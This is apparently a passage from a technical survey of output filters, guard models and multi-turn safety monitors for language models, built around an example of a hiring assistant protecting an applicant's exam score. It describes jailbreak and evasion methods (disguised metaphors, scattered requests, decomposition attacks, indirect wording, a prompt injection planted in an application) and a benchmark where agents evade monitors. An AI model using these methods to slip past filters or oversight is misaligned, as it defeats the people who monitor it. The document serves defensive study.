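Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relationship on seven models, with attacks that tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the model or recover text it had unlearned. For attacks that adapted each prompt to earlier responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attackers who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Hiding reasoning and probabilities,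 or making the model's word choices less random, slowed the attacks considerably.

These tests are better evidence for the inverse relationship than for any particular minimum number of queries. They estimated how much information leaked about whether an attack had succeeded, not about a secret such as Dana's score. The estimation methods also produce lower bounds on the leak, and a provider that underestimates the leak will overestimate how many queries an attacker needs.

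### What the defender has to know

To guarantee a limit on leakage, a provider needs to know what adversaries believe before they ask. If the provider's set of priors leaves out people who know that everyone who passes gets an interview, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover the manager who learned Dana's result from the schedule. If the set includes everyone who might be missing just one piece of information, almost any answer could reveal the secret to somebody, so the model can say very little. Pointwise maximal leakage doesn't remove this difficulty because, as *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) points out, it also depends on how likely each value of the secret was beforehand.

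No mechanism can prevent every inference. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) gives the example of job titles that strongly predict salaries. Anyone who knows a person's title can estimate their pay, even if the model never reveals it. Differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no one person's data changes the output much, can limit only what the model reveals beyond what people can already infer.

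The provider also has to list the restricted answers. The list is a single letter for a multiple-choice question, but for a request in ordinary language it includes every text that contains the forbidden knowledge. That list is as hard to write down as the set of forbidden outputs the new measure was supposed to replace.

An experiment can only give a lower bound on the worst-case leakage (the 0.5 in the randomised response example), because a stronger reader might get more from an answer than the reader tested. A random two-digit number starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and the best of the trained readers that Fairoze and colleagues tested reduced this to 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the true worst case is 1.0 nats and the provider believes it is 0.5, a model that answers one time in ten leaks twice the promised limit.

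A provider can avoid underestimating leakage by recording the most each answer could disclose, but this upper bound may be far above what a typical answer reveals. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that keeps private documents on the user's device while a larger cloud model helps write the answers. A ledger records an upper bound on what each answer discloses to the cloud service. The median bound was 10 nats, and the average for step-by-step answers to mathematics problems was 52 to 72 nats. With a cap of 16 nats per answer, the system kept much of its benefit on a question-answering test. A four-digit code contains only 9.2 nats, so an answer could reveal the whole code and stay within the cap.

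## Filters that judge one answer

Ordinary output filters compare each answer with descriptions or examples of forbidden text, using a word list, a measure of similarity or a trained classifier. This is simpler than capping leakage, which would require the provider to estimate what the answer reveals to every likely reader.

### What each kind of filter computes

A word list blocks any answer that contains a forbidden word or pattern. For the exam, the list might include "failed", "did not pass" and "50". It would catch "Dana scored 50" but let through the remark about her handwriting. It would also block "The projector failed, so use room 50." *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) notes that keywords detect slurs and open hate speech fairly easily, but that coded language and stereotypes are harder to detect automatically.

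An embedding filter converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then checks how closely the answer's vector points in the same direction as the vector of a forbidden example. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |*a*| is the length of the vector. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for how much the text is about exams and one for how much it is about manners. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and those numbers don't have such clear meanings.) The forbidden example "Dana failed the exam" might be (0.9, 0.1), "The exam starts at nine" (0.9, 0.2), and the remark about handwriting (0.2, 0.9). The harmless sentence about the starting time has a similarity of 0.99 to the forbidden example, while the remark has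 a similarity of 0.32. Any threshold low enough to block the remark would also block the harmless sentence.

Better examples can help a filter catch implied meaning. *HatePrototypes* (2025) describes classifying texts by their similarity to a typical vector for each class, instead of using a guard model's own verdict. On a dataset of stereotypes and implied prejudice, this raised Llama Guard's score from 52 to 70 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. To use this method, the company would need a collection of remarks that imply exam results.

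A classifier learns from labeled examples to estimate the probability that a text breaks a rule. Guard models such as Llama Guard 3 work this way, often with a fixed list of harms. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Even a direct leak such as "Dana failed the exam" fits none of them, so ShieldGemma would probably let it through.

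Other guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input, so the company could write a rule against stating or implying exam results. But a filter that reads only the answer would have to treat the remark about handwriting the same way no matter what the manager had asked.

### Guard models on implied content

Much of the research on implied content concerns prejudice. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, took 4,745 hateful posts and had a language model rewrite each one as a calm argument. Each rewrite states a widely shared value and a claim about a group, and leaves the reader to conclude that the group should be restricted or excluded. The model also wrote two vaguer versions, one with a coded reference to the group and one with disclaimers and insinuation. The table shows the share that each model flagged. The first three are guard models, and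 GPT-5 mini is a general-purpose model instructed to moderate.

| Model | Original post | Calm argument | Coded reference | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 58% | 28% | 71% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |

The measured drop is somewhat too large. Su and colleagues kept an original post only if most of 11 detectors flagged it, and those detectors included versions of all three guards. When people checked a sample, they found a hostile message in only 64% of the insinuating versions, so even a perfect filter would have scored well below 100%, though still far above ShieldGemma or Llama Guard.

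Su and colleagues did not measure how often the guards flagged harmless text, but they did test general-purpose models on a mix of hateful and harmless arguments. GPT-5 mini classified 73% of the arguments correctly, compared with 95% on an older test of hate speech detection.

Su and colleagues also wrote out the unstated premise of each argument. With the premise supplied, Qwen3 4B, another general-purpose model, flagged 92% of the insinuating posts, up from 23%. The researchers conclude that models can recognize hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. However, the premise is often hostile itself ("this group harms our community"), so the model may have flagged the premise without connecting it to the post.

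False positives make it harder to compare how filters handle explicit and implied content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table compares the services' results on one dataset of explicit hate speech and another of stereotypes and implied prejudice.

| Service | Recall, explicit | False positives, explicit | Recall, implied | False positives, implied |
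|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92% | 8% | 75% | 13% |
| Perspective | 79% | 3% | 45% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 17% | 47% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 72% | 20% | 58% | 32% |
| Google | 98% | 58% | 78% | 50% |

Every service had lower recall on implied prejudice than on explicit prejudice. Some of the difference may come from length, since the explicit comments were longer and all five services seemed to do better on longer texts. On a third dataset, of short explicit posts, the services wrongly flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts.

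Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". In one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. A filter that relies on such words will flag harmless sentences that name a group and miss hostile ones that don't. Recognizing some hostile sentences also takes background knowledge. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports average recall of 75% for a system of several cooperating models, compared with 42% to 59% for single prompts. The system's remaining errors included stereotypes that require social and political knowledge to recognize.

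A guard can perform poorly even when it sees the prompt as well as the answer. *AERIC* (2026) reports two tests of guards that see both, one on dialogues whose safety depends on context and one on subtly harmful advice. Scores are areas under the curve, and guessing would give 0.5. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 0.69 on the dialogues and 0.68 on the advice. ShieldGemma scored 0.49 on the dialogues and 0.37 on the advice, so it usually rated harmful advice as safer than harmless advice.

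### Blunt wording as a sign of harm

A fair comparison should change only the wording of the requests and keep the false positive rate fixed. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. He then tested 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent. Gemma 4 31B, the model the guards were supposed to protect, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts.

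| Guard | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, indirect requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 55% |

The last column matters most in practice, because Gemma refused the other requests without a guard. Combining guards barely helped, since they tended to miss the same requests. Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request if either monitor did. With the overall false positive rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor.

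Karne also tested why this happens by altering Qwen3Guard's internal activations without changing the text. He calculated how the activations typically change between an indirect request and its blunt version, then added that change to the activations for the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard then flagged all of these requests, up from 26%. A change calculated only from harmless prompts raised the rate to 96%, so the guard was responding partly to bluntness rather than harm.

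Retraining corrected much of this. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its recall on answered indirect requests in a separate test set rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training had been harmful. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings to the training data cut this to 1.1% and left recall at 89%. However, the retrained guard flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4% before retraining.

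These were requests, but some of the same guards also filter answers, and a guard that mistakes bluntness for harm in a request may do the same with an answer. Such a guard could miss the remark about Dana's handwriting, which conveys an exam result very indirectly.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

If a manager asks "Did Dana score at least 60?", the answer "No" reveals that Dana scored below 60, but a classifier that checks only the output receives one harmless word. Attackers can deliberately make an output's meaning depend on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how testers of Anthropic's earlier safeguards did this by having the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones or use metaphors that made sense only with the prompt. Some testers also scattered a forbidden request through a longer text so that the input classifier would not recognize it.

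The earlier safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, date from 2025. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked only the answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

Disguising a request has a drawback for the attacker too, because the model answers less accurately. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two results worried Anthropic's researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

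To address this, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first. As the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words) together with the prompt and the rest of the conversation. If it detects forbidden content, the system stops the answer. The system stores its calculations for earlier text so that it does not have to repeat them for each batch.

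Anthropic compared the two systems by paying outside testers to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks on the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000, which is about half the rate. With so few successes, the difference could be luck. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four successes on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

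Testers also needed more time to defeat the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier required 50% more computation than the older system.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. A false positive at this stage only adds some computation, since the main classifier still decides whether to block the answer. The small classifier can therefore use a low threshold and miss few attacks. Together with newer classifiers and a more efficient pipeline, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed.

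The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses activations the model has already computed while writing:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* holds a learned weight for each one, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

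Training the probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the training labels cover whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest, so it does not penalize the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer. It also averages the score over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from triggering a flag.

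In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone on about 7,000 earlier attack attempts.

| System | Computation, relative to older system | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
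|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, in which the system flagged one query in 2,000. This includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate. But nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher, and it is far below the false positive rates of the moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues tested.

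The final system also held up well in over 1,700 hours of testing, which found one serious vulnerability and no attack that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Neither result shows an improvement over the previous version. At that version's rate, the same number of queries would have produced between one and two serious vulnerabilities. The same kind of testing had also found no attack on the previous version that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the program found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

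None of this testing measured how well the system recognizes implied content. An attack had to produce detailed answers about weapons, so a hint would have scored nothing. Karne's results suggest that probes alone don't solve the problem. Two probes he trained on Gemma's activations flagged only 21% and 22% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, and three of the four guard models flagged more. To protect Dana's result, the company would need an exchange classifier with its own rules, and the classifier would still have to infer what the remark about handwriting means.

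### Whether a filter on meaning can be complete

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter based on meaning can catch everything. It makes one claim about undecidability and another about composition.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that any question about what a program does is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a model writes a program that searches the whole numbers for one with a certain property and prints Dana's score if it finds one. To determine whether the program will ever print the score, a filter has to determine whether such a number exists, and no algorithm can do that for every property.

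The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify, including some harmless ones.

Glukhov and colleagues offer a related argument about disguised answers for real systems with limited memory. If the user and the model can agree on any reversible code, then any permitted answer could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that sees only the answer would have to allow everything or block everything. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this strict result does not cover filters that read the prompt and answer together, because the prompt may contain the code. The argument therefore supports changing from an output-only classifier to an exchange classifier. It also assumes that the model can apply any code perfectly, whereas the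 attacks on Claude Opus 4 made its answers much less accurate.

Even if a filter judges every single answer correctly, Glukhov and colleagues observe that a user can still obtain a forbidden text in parts over separate conversations, which is called a decomposition attack. This claim about composition does not depend on undecidability or hidden codes. It applies to both word lists and classifiers, because neither has the other parts to examine.

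Even a filter that permits only the answers "yes" and "no" can let Dana's score leak, because seven such answers can distinguish 128 possibilities and her score has only 101 possible values. But each question would mention her score, so a filter that also checks the questions could stop this. Glukhov and colleagues' version assumes that the provider does little to filter prompts. They also note that the user must know how the parts fit together. A model that can output every letter of the alphabet has not revealed a secret to someone who does not know which letters to combine.

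### Reducing risk without catching everything

An incomplete filter can still be useful. The same theorem applies to virus scanners, and people still run them. Glukhov and colleagues agree that providers can reduce the risk and recommend standard security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

A filter's effectiveness depends on what it has to detect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in one curated set while blocking 9% of permitted cases. It flagged only 54% of attempts to hijack an AI agent with planted instructions, at about the same false positive rate.

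Undecidability explains little of why filters miss implied content. The posts in SoftHateBench are a few sentences long and contain no programs, and most people could find the hostile message. Karne more than tripled Qwen3Guard's recall by changing its training data, so the old recall was far below any theoretical limit. Better training could also help an exchange classifier recognize the remark about handwriting.

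The measurements support the composition claim much more strongly. The guards in the DecompBench tests were mostly correct when they labeled the subtasks benign, so training them to flag those subtasks would make them block matched benign requests too.

Access control avoids the need to recognize a hint. If the company kept exam results out of every session with a hiring manager, the assistant could not imply a result it did not have. But it could still share the interview schedule, which would reveal the result to a manager who knew the rule about interviews.

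## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A conversation monitor judges what all the messages reveal together, such as Dana's score in the example of the two averages. An exchange classifier judges only the latest answer, using the earlier messages as context.

### What the monitor reads and what it judges

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: its view (which messages it reads), its cadence (when it scores) and its scoring rule (what the score measures). Most of their monitors are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10. A monitor flags a conversation the first time its score, usually an average of five ratings, reaches a threshold.

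Monitors that read more of the conversation need more computation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 2,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far after each message processes 21,000, and 82,000 if the conversation is twice as long. Using smaller models can partly offset this. On decomposition attacks, a model with only 2 billion parameters still reached an area under the curve of at least 0.90 when it read the full history. Asking monitors to reason step by step made them write 38 to 113 times as much text but changed the area under the curve by only −0.02 to +0.04.

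How early a monitor can flag a conversation depends on which messages it scores. A monitor that scores only the agent's messages can't flag a request until the agent has begun to respond. Scoring the user's messages too allows an earlier flag, but each extra score gives a harmless conversation another chance to cross the threshold.

The scoring rule matters most when someone other than the user tries to misuse the agent. Suppose a candidate's application contains a hidden line telling the assistant to email everyone's exam results to an outside address. Planting an instruction in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. If the assistant ignores the line, a monitor that judges the text still finds a malicious instruction, while one that judges the agent's actions finds nothing wrong. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read everything and rated the overall intent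 had an area under the curve of 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing. Telling it to rate the agent's current action instead raised this to 0.985. On decomposition attacks, the same change lowered the area under the curve only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952.

### How small pieces of evidence add up

Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with the hiring assistant is an attempt to work out a confidential result, and a question about the average for part of a group is three times as likely in such a conversation as in an ordinary one. One such question raises the odds of an attempt from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of 0.3%. A stateless monitor scores each question alone, so its estimate stays at 0.3% however many the manager asks. A stateful monitor triples the odds with each question, so its estimate reaches 2.6% after three questions, 20% after five and 69% after seven. With a threshold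 of 50%, it flags the seventh question.

The multiplication assumes that each question is independent evidence. But once someone has asked three such questions, a fourth is unsurprising whatever their purpose. An analyst writing a report might well ask seven, so a monitor that kept multiplying by three would become far too confident.

Instead of estimating what the user wants, a monitor can keep track of what the user has learned. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a graph of what the model has disclosed so far. Each person, organization or place in the conversation is a point in the graph, and the system records which facts about it the model has given away. Every fact has a weight for its sensitivity: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The score is

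*S* = Σₖ (*w*ₖ × *a*ₖ²) / Σₖ *m*ₖ

For each person *k*, *w*ₖ is the total weight of the facts disclosed, *a*ₖ is the share of the listed facts disclosed, and *m*ₖ is the total weight if the model disclosed them all. Squaring the share makes the score rise faster as a profile nears completion. If the company lists four facts about Dana, the score develops like this:

| Latest fact disclosed | Total weight | Share of facts | Score |
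|---|---|---|---|
| Name (public) | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.004 |
| Job applied for (internal) | 0.15 | 2/4 | 0.05 |
| Current salary (confidential) | 0.35 | 3/4 | 0.28 |
| Exam result (restricted) | 0.70 | 4/4 | 1.00 |

The suggested warning level for the graph is 0.20, so the third fact triggers a warning before the assistant reveals the exam result. None of the four facts would trigger a warning alone. Even the exam result scores only 0.03 if the assistant discloses it first, so the company would still need a filter on single answers.

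If the formula's denominator covers everyone mentioned so far, as it suggests, disclosing a second candidate's name after Dana's salary would lower the score from 0.28 to 0.14 and cancel the warning. The graph would also miss the two averages, because neither answer mentions Dana and the system would have nothing to record about her.

Mishra and colleagues combine the graph with measures of how far the conversation has drifted from its opening topic and whether the model is refusing less often than before. They tested the combination on artificial conversations of eight user messages each, half of them harmful and half harmless but on similar topics. The weighted sum of the three signals had an area under the curve of only 0.60. It did very well on requests split into parts (0.985) and on gradual pressure (1.00), but the area was only 0.16 for conversations that collect facts about a person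 or organization, which the graph is meant to detect. The weighted sum was usually lower for harmful conversations of that kind than for harmless ones.

The paper's ablations suggest that the drift signal caused this failure. Removing it raised the result from 0.16 to 0.68, while removing the graph lowered the result to 0.00. The paper instead attributes the failure to the graph, because many of the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the harmful ones.

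A small neural network trained on the signals did much better, scoring 0.99, but its score fell to 0.83 when GPT-4o mini paraphrased the artificial conversations. A variant trained to ignore differences between kinds of attack scored 0.92 on both the original and paraphrased conversations. Neither design reliably recognized kinds of attack that were missing from its training. The variant scored only 0.26 on split requests after training on four other kinds.

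Giving a language model the transcript worked better. GPT-4o mini separated the harmful and harmless conversations perfectly, and the guard model Qwen3Guard nearly did. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, the variant 0.93 and Llama Guard 3 0.70. These figures may be too high, because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a detector could have relied on differences in style. The original network caught only 21% of the human-written attacks, at a false positive rate of 1.8%, when its threshold was chosen on the artificial conversations.

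The signals were not clearly faster to compute either. They took 73 milliseconds per message in an eight-message conversation, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds for the whole transcript. A better reason to keep such a graph is that it can show a reviewer which disclosures led to a flag.

### Whether the flag comes in time

Most tests count a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a success, even if it comes too late to stop the agent from sending out confidential data. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also records when the first flag comes. Its main set has 1,165 conversations in which an agent carries out a series of requests. In 582 of them, a harmful goal is split across the requests, usually about seven per conversation. The other 583 are benign. A second set of 582 mixes harmless requests in with the harmful ones. The benchmark also includes 2,828 injection cases and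 1,644 conversations that end in a refusal, for a total of about 6,200.

For each harmful conversation, the researchers define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it achieves the overall goal. In one conversation with messages numbered 0 to 71, the agent is still preparing at message 14, commits to its first harmful action at 25 and achieves the goal at 68. A first flag at 14 is early, one at 25 or 67 is in the window, and one at 71 is late. The median window for decomposition attacks is 10 messages long.

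The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 with prompted language models and 3 with guard models. The table shows results for four of the prompted configurations on both decomposition sets, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false positives allowed on at most 10% of benign conversations.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
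| The agent's current message | The action | 78% | 33% |
| The full history | The overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The full history | The current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected from the full history | How suspicious the agent is | 93% | 50% |

Reading the full history raised recall, but the monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing of the four. The best timing result for any configuration on these two sets was 54%, with Qwen3.6 as the monitor.

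Even these timing figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked each threshold after seeing the results. When they instead set thresholds in advance from small random samples of benign conversations, the timing figures averaged over 500 samples were 33%, 4%, 26% and 36%, in the order of the table. By this measure, the monitor that read only the current message had better timing than the one that judged the same actions with the full history.

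Nearly all the flags outside the window were early. Late flags occurred in at most 3% of harmful conversations. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation for the harmful act, such as drafting a fraudulent message that the agent had not yet sent. Two were on actions that were arguably harmful already, and one had no basis. Many of the intent monitor's early flags came on the user's request, one message before the agent committed to it. Moving those flags to the agent's next message raises the monitor's timing result from 17% to 41%.

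An early flag can therefore be what a defender wants. If the monitor flags the manager's request for the second average, the company can still withhold the number, although the benchmark would give no credit for that flag. A flag on the first request would be much harder to justify, because the manager has not yet asked for anything unusual.

### Flags on requests that the model refuses

Pramod and colleagues tested how monitors treat refusals by cutting harmful conversations off just before the agent's first harmful commitment and adding a refusal. The agent does nothing harmful in these conversations, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive. With most models, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations, well above the 10% limit. Nearly all of those flags were on the preparation before the refusal.

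The monitor that judged overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of conversations with nine of the ten models tested. Most models also rated the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for malice. This monitor was instructed to rate intent, and a refusal to continue because the requests look like fraud is good evidence that the user intends fraud.

Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on how the operator uses it. It is useless for blocking an answer that the model has already declined to give, and reviewing it takes time. But an operator deciding whether to restrict an account might still want to know that the user tried to get the answer.

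### Artificial conversations and a limited adversary

Gemma 4 wrote almost all the agent's messages in the benchmark, invented the results of the agent's actions, and served as one of the two main monitors. Other monitor models gave similar results, but they all read the same conversations. Gemma was also given the harmful goal when it wrote the decomposition conversations, so it might have left clues that real agents would not. The researchers found no sign of such clues when they regenerated 50 conversations without giving Gemma the goal. The monitor's area under the curve over the first eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881.

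The harm windows are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 marked where each decomposition window opened, and a second model marked exactly the same message in 27 of 40 cases. Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful conversations. The recall and timing figures exclude those 105.

The users in these conversations follow a script and never react to the monitor. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but a determined attacker could lower it further. In a small exploratory test, a model rewrote parts of conversations that the monitor had flagged, using the monitor's stated reasons as feedback. It escaped detection in at most 5 of 40 conversations, but it could not change what the agent did. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors, in which the agent is the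 adversary. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of those attacks in all ten trials, at a false positive rate of 1%. A real user who could try different requests and see which ones got through would probably do better than the rewriting model, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much better.

It also provides little evidence on whether monitors catch hints, because its agents do harm mainly through tools, by sending messages or opening files. A monitor could recognize those actions without being able to tell what a remark about handwriting implies.

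### Stories whose meaning is spread over several pictures

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu et al., 2026), a study of picture stories, comes closer to implied meaning. It reproduces two pictures from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and wealthy. Neither picture shows the lawyer cheating the couple, but a reader who assumes the pictures belong together will supply that antisemitic claim. This is much like the reasoning Grice described for conversation.

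Image generators can now keep the same characters from one request to the next, so a user can order such a story one picture at a time. Leng and colleagues adapted 55 stories from posts on the forum 4chan, most of them hateful toward a social group. They prepared each story in two languages and three visual styles and ran every version three times on five image generators. The generators produced all the pictures in 94% to 98% of attempts, and human annotators judged 80% to 99% of the finished stories hateful. The two generators with the lowest rates scored lower because they often garbled the Chinese lettering that some stories depended on, not because they were safer.

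Detectors missed many of these stories even when they received all the pictures together. The test set had 969 hateful stories and 990 harmless ones with similar scenes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, flagged 67.5% of the hateful stories, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.4%.

The same Gemini model did far better as a monitor that read all the user's prompts before the generator made each new picture. It flagged 97.3% of hateful prompt sequences, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. When the user supplied the first picture, so that part of the story was missing from the prompts, it flagged 92.6%.

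One likely reason is that the prompts describe in words what a viewer would have to notice in the pictures. Detection from finished pictures also improved, to 80.2%, when a model described them before judging the story. But some prompts are more openly harmful than the pictures they produce. In one published example, the last prompt contains the dehumanizing remark, so a monitor might have caught it from that prompt alone.

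The false positive rates are also less certain than they look. The 1.8% rate comes from 2 false positives in 110 harmless prompt sequences. When the user supplied a picture, there were no false positives in 990 stories, but those stories were all versions of the same 55, a narrow sample of what people ask image generators to draw.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

These tests contain a large share of harmful cases, whereas misuse is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 10 of every million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has the 96% recall and 10% false positive rate from the benchmark:

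- **Harmful conversations flagged:** 10 × 0.96 = 9.6
- **Harmless conversations flagged:** 999,990 × 0.10 = 99,999

Only about one flag in 10,400 is correct. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need more than 3,300 hours to find fewer than ten harmful conversations. A monitor that read only the current message would find 7.8 of them at the same false positive rate. Reading the full history therefore catches about two more harmful conversations per million and does not reduce the number of false alarms.

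A stricter threshold would help, if one were available. The next table holds recall at 96%, although in practice recall would fall as the threshold rose.

| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,999 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Most of the monitors in the benchmark can't meet the stricter limits in this table. Pramod and colleagues tested the three main Gemma monitors on both kinds of attack, with a 2% limit on false positives. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the limit, because more than 2% of the benign conversations received the highest possible score.

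A flag from such a monitor multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 9.6 (0.96 / 0.10). A flag is too weak to justify blocking a user, but it can select conversations for a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the flagged conversations that are harmful and 0.1% of those that are harmless. That would leave about 9 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, which a few reviewers could read in a day.

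An error rate of 0.1% may be unrealistic for the second check, because the harmless conversations that the first check flags are the ones that look most suspicious. Some of these will be matched benign requests, and rereading the same text may not be enough to distinguish them from an attacker's requests.

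## Monitors that judge the user's purpose

An intent-aware monitor states what the user is probably trying to achieve, then judges that goal. When the manager asks for a second average, the monitor might write that the manager seems to be working out the only internal applicant's score. It would then flag the conversation because the company forbids that.

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind, a language model that checks requests before they reach the model it protects. The monitor reads the whole conversation, infers the intent behind the request, explains its reasoning and refuses if it considers the intent malicious. It votes several times, and unless one verdict leads by at least two votes, it reconsiders the request along with the arguments for both. A written account of the user's goal is easier to review than a suspicion score, because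 a reviewer can see whether the monitor misunderstood the request.

### Intent and content as separate labels

A manager who asks for Dana's score and gets a refusal has tried to obtain restricted content, but nothing has leaked. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) separates the attempt from the result by giving each conversation two labels. Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means harmful material in the conversation. The table applies the four combinations to the hiring assistant and suggests a response to each.

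| Intent | Content | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The manager asks for Dana's score and the assistant refuses | Log the attempt and watch for repeats |
| No | Yes | The manager asks for a summary of Dana's application, and the summary includes her score | Block the answer and correct the assistant, but take no action against the manager |
| Yes | Yes | The manager asks for Dana's score and gets it | Block the answer, repair the safeguard and review the account |
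| No | No | The manager asks when the exam took place | None |

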